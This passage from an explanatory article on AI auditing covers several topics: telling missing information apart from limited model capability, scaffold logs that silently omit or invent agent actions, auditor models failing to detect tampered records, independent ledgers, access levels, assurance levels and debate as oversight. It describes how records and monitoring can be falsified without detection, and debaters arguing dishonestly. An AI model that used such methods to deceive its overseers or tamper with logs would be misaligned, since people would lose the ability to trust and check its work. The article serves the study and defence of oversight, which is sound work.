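| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 63.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 65.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 49.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% |

Lin and colleagues report that many failures began before any action, when agents stopped before finishing their checks or acted too soon. Agents that had established the facts usually carried out a single action correctly. The researchers also changed the available evidence in some cases and found that agents sometimes retrieved relevant information but acted even though the decisive piece was missing.

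Each column uses different cases, so the drop from the first column to the others is not an exact measure of the effect of having to investigate. The standard is also strict. The benchmark's designers decided which facts each case requires, and an agent that reaches the right decision without checking all of them fails. This is reasonable for refunds and medical orders, where an agent that skips a check and gets lucky once may make a serious mistake the next time, but a company whose mistakes do less harm could accept fewer checks.

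### Information that the model could have obtained

Suppose the auditor model has a tool for querying the approvals register but never uses it, and reports that the agent did nothing wrong. Calling this "missing information" without explanation would suggest that the company should supply more records, when the model already had access to the register.

It therefore helps to ask separately whether the model had the fact when it answered and whether it could have obtained it. "Could have obtained" needs a definition, since a sufficiently determined investigator can obtain almost anything. A workable definition is that the model could have obtained the fact if its tools and permissions could reach a source containing it, its instructions described the tool, and it had enough budget left to use the tool. If a login failed or the tool was undocumented, the fault is in the set-up.

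The best way to show that information was obtainable is for a person or another agent to obtain it with the same tools, permissions and budget. AuditBench comes close to this, because the second version of the text-completion tool found evidence through the same kind of access that the plain tool gave. If nobody succeeds, the information may not have been obtainable.

An unread record counts against the model only if the facts it already had left the answer open and the record might have settled it. In the company's case, the approval time could change the answer, but the server's temperature could not, so the model had no need to look up the temperature. Lin and colleagues' rule for agents follows the same reasoning. An agent should keep investigating an open question while it can still obtain relevant evidence, and stop without acting if the question is still open afterwards. For an auditor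 model, stopping means returning the verdict "undecidable".

Once the company knows that the model could have read the register, it can find out why the model did not by repeating the question with more help each time.

| Help given | If this is the first step that produces the right answer |
|---|---|
| A general instruction to check all relevant records | The model can investigate but does not do so by habit |
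| An instruction to query the approvals register | The model can query the register but did not see that it mattered |
| The register's entry in the prompt | The model has trouble using the tool or finding the entry |
| None of these | The model probably cannot draw the conclusion from the two times |

Each step needs several attempts, because a model that queries the register half the time will sometimes query it without any help. In Roh and Han's study, forcing agents to open a document recovered many of the lost answers, which suggests that much of the problem there was a habit of not opening documents.

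An auditor model usually works without being told which record to open, and choosing the record is a large part of an auditor's job. A model that investigates only on request therefore lacks the capability to audit unsupervised, even though it can read registers. If the company instead wants to know what the model could do under the best conditions, which is the purpose of elicitation, the failure counts as a habit rather than a lack of capability, since the model can do the task when told to. The company can avoid an argument about labels by also reporting that the model answered correctly when instructed to open the register.

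### Records that leave things out

Sometimes no amount of investigation will reveal that information is missing, because the record looks complete. An agent's scaffold, the software that runs it, usually writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The title refers to the courtroom principle that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove what happened.

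Dai and colleagues found a natural example in SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold that accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends more than one, the scaffold rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the records of 19 out of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked calls that the model had made. Those records contain nothing false and no sign that anything is missing. Of 365 records that Dai and colleagues had not altered, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

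In one test of auditor models, five scaffolds carried out 14 programming tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent. Three auditor models then read the records of the runs, along with the failing test's output from before each run and the final changes to the code. In 74 to 91% of runs, they named the fault that the agent had worked on. When given only the final code, they did so in at most 17%, so the records contained the information they needed for this question.

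The auditor models did much worse when Dai and colleagues asked whether someone had tampered with a record. The researchers copied 115 records and changed each copy by removing, altering or inventing a single entry.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
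| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate is less useful than it looks. If 50 out of 1,000 records were altered, Gemini would flag about 42 of them and about 400 of the 950 unaltered ones, so only about one in ten flagged records would be altered. Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 25 altered records and 48 unaltered ones.

In a separate test, Dai and colleagues made one scaffold omit a model reply from its record in each of 14 runs. They asked two of the auditor models whether these 14 records were faithful, and asked the same about 14 honest records from the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones for which it gave a readable answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the incomplete records and 11 of the honest ones unfaithful. Neither could tell the incomplete records from the honest ones, although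 a test with so few records could have missed a modest ability.

When the scaffold instead inserted a sentence that the agent had never written, and Dai and colleagues asked directly whether the record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 records and DeepSeek flagged 11. But when they asked only what had happened in the run, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the inserted sentence as the agent's own report every time.

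Most of the missed omissions were due to missing information rather than the readers' limited capability. If a removed reply leaves no trace, no reader can distinguish the record from an honest one. Dai and colleagues also deliberately made their 115 alterations hard to detect, refining them until a strong model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. A more capable reader with the same record would probably have missed many of the same changes.

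Another of their results does point to a weakness in the models. Each auditor model had to quote the passages that supported its answers and say whether each passage rested on anything beyond the agent's own words, such as "I have checked the file". The records contained enough information to settle this, since a fixed rule for each record format could identify who had written each passage. By that rule, 69% of Claude Sonnet 5's citations had support beyond the agent's words, compared with 41% of Gemini's and 48% of DeepSeek's. The models labelled 87%, 96% and 94% of their citations, respectively, as having it.

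### A second writer

A better reader would not help with omissions, so Dai and colleagues tried a second record. A scaffold has to send requests to the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its log. The researchers ran the agents inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that recorded these requests and actions in a ledger the scaffold could not change. Fixed rules then compared the log with the ledger to find entries the scaffold had left out, which appear only in the ledger, and entries it had made up, which appear only in the log.

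The rules for one set of runs, with GPT-5.5 as the agent, were fixed before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 unaltered records. By the formula for repeated failures, zero alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. On another set, with records in five formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations.

"Unaltered" here means only that the researchers had not changed the record. The 84 include the SWE-agent runs, so the absence of alarms can't mean that all 84 records were complete.

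Giving the auditor models the ledger did not by itself improve their answers about the fault. On the original runs, the share of faults they named changed by two percentage points or less, and on the GPT-5.5 runs Claude Sonnet 5's share fell by six points. They could already identify most faults without the ledger. The ledger was useful because it could be systematically compared with the scaffold's record, and the company would do better to have a program make that comparison than a model.

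A digital signature cannot replace a second writer, because it detects only changes made after an entry is written. When Dai and colleagues made a scaffold omit or invent entries as it wrote, its own tamper check still passed on all 28 records. The second writer also has to be independent, since a firm that controls both the scaffold and the sandbox could falsify both accounts. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the model provider's stored copies of the calls provided a third account, which the sandbox's operator did not write, and they matched the ledger exactly.

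In the deleted-file case, the approvals register is a second record that the agent cannot edit. If the agent's log had listed an approval at 14:05 and the register had only the one at 14:10, the company would have found the discrepancy by comparing the two, however convincing the log looked by itself.

### Evidence from the wrong case

Giving an auditor model more evidence creates the opposite danger, that it will cite evidence unrelated to the case. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this with 60 passages from AI policies and regulations. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to write a report on each passage, identify the obligations in it and cite evidence for its findings.

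Yoo kept the passage and instructions the same and varied the supporting evidence in ten ways, producing 600 reports. For some reports, the auditor model received notes on the passage's wording. For others, it received "white box" evidence, descriptions of the internal activity of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. In a control, Yoo gave the auditor model internal evidence in the same format from a different passage, without telling it.

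Internal evidence led to longer lists of citations. Reports with internal evidence cited 10.1 pieces of evidence on average, compared with 3.9 for reports with notes on the wording. When the internal evidence came from the wrong passage, the average was still 9.7. Some entries described features of Gemma's internal activity in readable labels. The auditor cited 93% of these when they came from the right passage and 96% when they came from the wrong one.

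Reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5, using summaries they had written before seeing any reports. Internal evidence hardly changed how correct the reports were (4.60, compared with 4.68 for notes on the wording), but the average score for how closely their claims were tied to the text of the passage fell from 4.52 to 3.25. With both kinds of evidence, that score was 4.50 and the reports were slightly more useful, but misuse of evidence still rose in all 60 cases.

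When the auditor model was given evidence from the wrong passage, 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct but relied heavily on the irrelevant evidence. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The auditor model could read the policy passage, so it usually reached the right conclusions, but it then cited irrelevant evidence for them.

An accuracy score doesn't reveal this failure. The model had everything it needed for a correct report but lacked the ability, or perhaps the tendency, to reject evidence that did not fit. The entries probably contained signs of the mismatch, because some of the internal evidence refers to particular stretches of text, which would have come from the other passage. Yoo's auditor is a small model that others have long since overtaken, and a stronger one might detect the mismatch more often. The results also concern passages that a model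 can interpret without the evidence. In an audit where the evidence is the only source, relying on evidence from the wrong case would usually produce a wrong answer.

The company can run the same control on its own auditor model. It would give the model the agent's log and a page of the approvals register from another week, then ask whether the agent had deleted the price list without approval. A good auditor replies that the page does not cover the date of the deletion and that it cannot answer without the right page. If the model answers "yes" and cites an approval from the wrong week, its earlier correct answers are weaker evidence that it was comparing the times.

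## Matching the remedy and the reported claim to the cause

When the auditor model answers "no" to the deleted-file question, the company has to decide what to repair and what to write in its report, and both depend on the cause. The company should check the possible causes in a fixed order, because missing an early fault, such as a register that never reached the prompt, makes the later checks misleading.

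| Check, in this order | Result that points to this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the supplied material answer the question? | The model had only the log, so the right verdict was "undecidable" | Add the register, and offer "undecidable" as an answer |
| 2. Did the set-up work? | The saved prompt lacks the register, or the grading program misread the answer | Repair the software and repeat the test |
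| 3. Does full information fix the failure? | The model answers "yes" once it has both documents | Supply the register every time, or tell the model to query it |
| 4. Does more elicitation fix it? | The model answers "yes" only when it can think first | Allow thinking in the auditing tool |
| None of these fixes it | The model still places the approval before the deletion | Use another model, further training, or a program that compares the times |

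For the first two checks, someone only has to read the documents, the saved prompt and the graded answer, while the other two require running the model repeatedly.

A failure can have more than one cause. If the register was missing, the company supplies it and asks again, and a model that still answers "no" goes on to the fourth check. If the model fails that too, a short program may be a better repair than a better model, since it can compare 14:07 with 14:10 without error. The company then needs a model that can order events only if the records are hard for a program to read, as emails are.

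### What an auditor can see

The company owns its register and can add it to a prompt in minutes. An outside auditor has to ask for such material, and several of the tests that distinguish the causes also require access to the model's internals or training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the forms of access in the table. The last column applies the paper's categories to the question of why a model failed.

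| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Adding documents, changing the prompt, repeating the question |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Checking whether the right answer was a close second |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune it | Probing for stored facts, fine-tuning |
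| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as training data, code and internal test results | Searching the training data, checking which tools and instructions the deployed model had |

An auditor may need more than one of these. Someone with all of a model's weights still can't search its training data, for instance.

Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests can reveal a fault by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of queries can rule a fault out without further assumptions. Black-box access also makes it hard to tell which part of a system caused a behavior. If a chatbot refuses a question, an auditor can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model or a separate filter produced it, although the remedies differ.

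In one example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what each would like to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare answers, but white-box access also lets them train a probe to read the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no probe can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter either side. Casper and colleagues regard this result as stronger evidence than a collection of harmless answers, though they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

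They argue from earlier research and did not audit the same model with different kinds of access, so they can't say how many faults a black-box audit would miss. The most useful test for telling missing information from limited capability is to add the documents and ask again, which black-box access already allows.

Deeper access also brings a risk that someone leaks the model's weights or the developer's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection:

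- **Technical.** The auditor sends programs to run on the developer's servers and never receives the weights. The auditor can first write the programs using a mock copy of the model. Some results would still reveal too much, because an auditor could use them to reconstruct the weights.
- **Physical.** The auditor works at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.
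- **Legal.** Contracts and regulations punish auditors who disclose secrets or have conflicts of interest, as they do in finance.

They argue that these measures could make an auditor no riskier than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. But they note that nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access flexible, thorough and secure at once.

### Four levels of assurance

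Access also limits how confident an auditor can be about a whole company. The AI Assurance Levels, a scale for audits of frontier AI developers published in January 2026, set out what an auditor needs for each degree of confidence. Each level includes the information from the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main information required | What the audit may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with their written reasoning and word probabilities; staff statements; a few internal documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
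| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; incident records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; all training data; detailed logs; relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
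| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; checks of the hardware; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The scale's designers roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

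The scale covers whole companies because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A developer may run an internal version with more permissions than the public one, or change the tools and instructions after the audit. In the deleted-file case, for example, if the company tests its auditor model without a tool for querying the register and someone adds the tool a month later, the old result no longer describes the system in use.

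At the higher levels, the auditor also needs evidence that the developer has left out nothing important. This is the problem of the missing log entry on a much larger scale, since someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The designers suggest rewarding whistleblowers and accounting for all of the developer's computing power, because unexplained use could indicate a hidden training run. Records from independent writers would also help.

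Each higher level exposes more confidential information. The records that would best reassure an outsider are often those that a competitor or a hostile government most wants to read. Developers can vet the auditors and divide the sensitive material among them. Cryptography may eventually let a developer prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but the methods still need too much computation to use at scale. The auditor also has secrets to protect, since a developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

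If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the designers want auditors to count the refusal against the developer. The refusal may justify withholding a favourable opinion of the developer, but it does not show whether the model has a particular capability.

### Debate when the judge lacks information or ability

Access does not help an auditor who can't follow the evidence. If nobody at the company can check a stronger model's conclusion, debate might help. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

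Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with gaps in both information and ability. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and gave the judge two possible answers to each question. In three sets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. Five other sets had no article, so a weaker judge differed from the debaters mainly in ability. The last set combined text with images that everyone could see.

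Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models took turns as judge. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the article.

| Judge | Judge can't see the article | No article (five text-only sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
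| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate helped three of the four judges when they lacked the article. Without an information gap, it clearly helped only GPT-3.5, and a *p*-value of 0.037 from one of several comparisons is weak evidence. Debate made no significant difference on the questions with images.

Every judge did best when Kenton and colleagues gave it the article, so the first remedy for a missing document is to supply it. Debate may be useful when the judge can't have the whole text, for example because most of it is confidential. Even then, the arguments may not be the most helpful part. Kenton and colleagues note that in an earlier study by Khan and colleagues, judges did better with verified quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

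The comparison between the two kinds of gap is not perfectly controlled, because most of the questions differ. One question set, GPQA, appeared in both groups, and in the information-gap version the debaters received an expert's explanation of the answer.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates without an information gap in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, so the judge had the information it needed but failed to use it. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had picked a reading that suited its answer. Another could not be settled without outside information. A better judge would have helped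 with most of the logic puzzles, but many of the TruthfulQA questions needed to be fixed first.

Asking a single strong model to explain its answer seems riskier than debate. When one model chose which answer to defend, the judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. In a debate, they noticed wrong choices much more often but also rejected more right ones. All of these models are long out of date.

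#### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 points about ten scientific and technological developments that the general public is unlikely to know well. One debate about supersonic aircraft was over whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Neither debater had a document that the judge lacked. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

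| Judge | Right before | Right after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes, better |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes, better |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, worse |

Another group of people questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

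The study's title overstates these results. GPT-5.2 did improve, and most of the models had little room to improve. After the debates, people were still less accurate than every model in the table except Gemma. The evidence about people is also weaker than it looks. Their first answers were worse than guessing, so some of the improvement could have come from guessing again. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

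Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The model judges probably knew the relevant facts from training, while most of the human judges probably did not know them. If so, the human judges may have improved because the debaters told them something new, and the study is weak evidence that debate makes up for a lack of ability. They call their interpretation tentative because they did not vary the size of the gap in information or in ability.

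In other runs, the models were assigned a general belief about each topic, which was false half the time. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but did not significantly change Claude Sonnet 4's. Each model was instructed both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction, in which case the fault would be in the set-up.

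Panels of seven judge models were also no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion after the debate raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of copies of one model. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different assigned personal background, so the improvement may not have come from mixing the models.

A company that wants to use debate should first test its judge on old incidents with known outcomes. It can compare how accurate the judge is alone, after a debate, and with all the documents. If the documents help and debate adds nothing, the company should spend its effort on getting the documents.

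### What each finding allows an auditor to write

If the auditor model fails the deleted-file question with only the log, the company can't conclude that the model "cannot detect unapproved deletions", because a user may supply the register. This mistake could be dangerous in a safety audit. If a model can't attack a particular program from memory, an auditor might report that it can't attack the program at all, even though an attacker could paste the program's manual into the prompt.

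| Finding | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with the log alone | "Given only the log, the model answered 'no' although the log did not settle the question." | "It cannot put events in order." |
| Wrong with the log alone, reliably right with both documents | "The model ordered these events correctly when it had both documents." | "It will notice when the register is missing." |
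| Wrong with both documents, reliably right with thinking | "The model needed to think first to order these events correctly." | "It lacks the ability." |
| Wrong with both documents despite better prompts, tools and more thinking | "The model did not order these events correctly under any of the conditions we tried." | "Nobody could get it to do so." |
| The register never reached the prompt | "The test was invalid." | Any claim about the model's ability |

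The fourth finding supports a claim of inability, but only within stated limits. If the model failed all 20 independent attempts at a question in one set-up, its chance of success on that question in that set-up is probably below 14%. The company would need to test the model on many different timelines to claim that it can't order events in general. The claim also depends on how hard the company tried to get a correct answer, so failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence than failure with three prompts.

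A typical conclusion at AAL-1 has similar limits. The auditor might report that a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader then knows how long the auditor looked and what access the auditor had, and can see that the auditor has not ruled out the capability.

If a judge picks the right answer after a debate, the auditor may report that the judge succeeded with those debaters, but not that the judge could have checked the answer alone.

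### What the report should disclose

Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditor had and which methods the auditor used. To let readers judge why a model failed, a report should state:

- the model's version and settings, its tools and instructions, and the date of the test
- every document in the prompt, any text that the software cut, and which other sources the model could reach and did open
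- the auditor's access to the model, and any requests that the developer refused
- the number of attempts at each question, the token limit, and every set-up the auditor tried, including those that did not help
- the number of questions excluded, the reasons, and the exclusion rule with the date on which the auditor fixed it

The auditor should set the exclusion rule before seeing any of the model's answers, and apply it equally to the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong. For example, the rule could exclude a question if two engineers who have not seen the model's answers both find a mistake in the answer key. If someone finds a fault later, the report can give the score with and without the affected questions.

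Undecidable questions should normally stay in the test and be scored separately, because recognising them is part of an auditor's job. An auditor who has to keep the questions secret can still publish how many there are and the rule for excluding questions, and show the questions to a regulator or a second auditor.

For the deleted-file question, the company's entry might read as follows (the details are invented):

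"We gave the model the agent's complete log and the approvals register for that day, and confirmed that both were in the prompt. It could answer 'yes', 'no' or 'undecidable', and could think for up to 50,000 tokens. It answered 'no' in all 20 attempts, and in another 20 when we told it to list the events in order. We excluded no attempts and did not try fine-tuning. Under these conditions, the model did not recognise that the approval came after the deletion."
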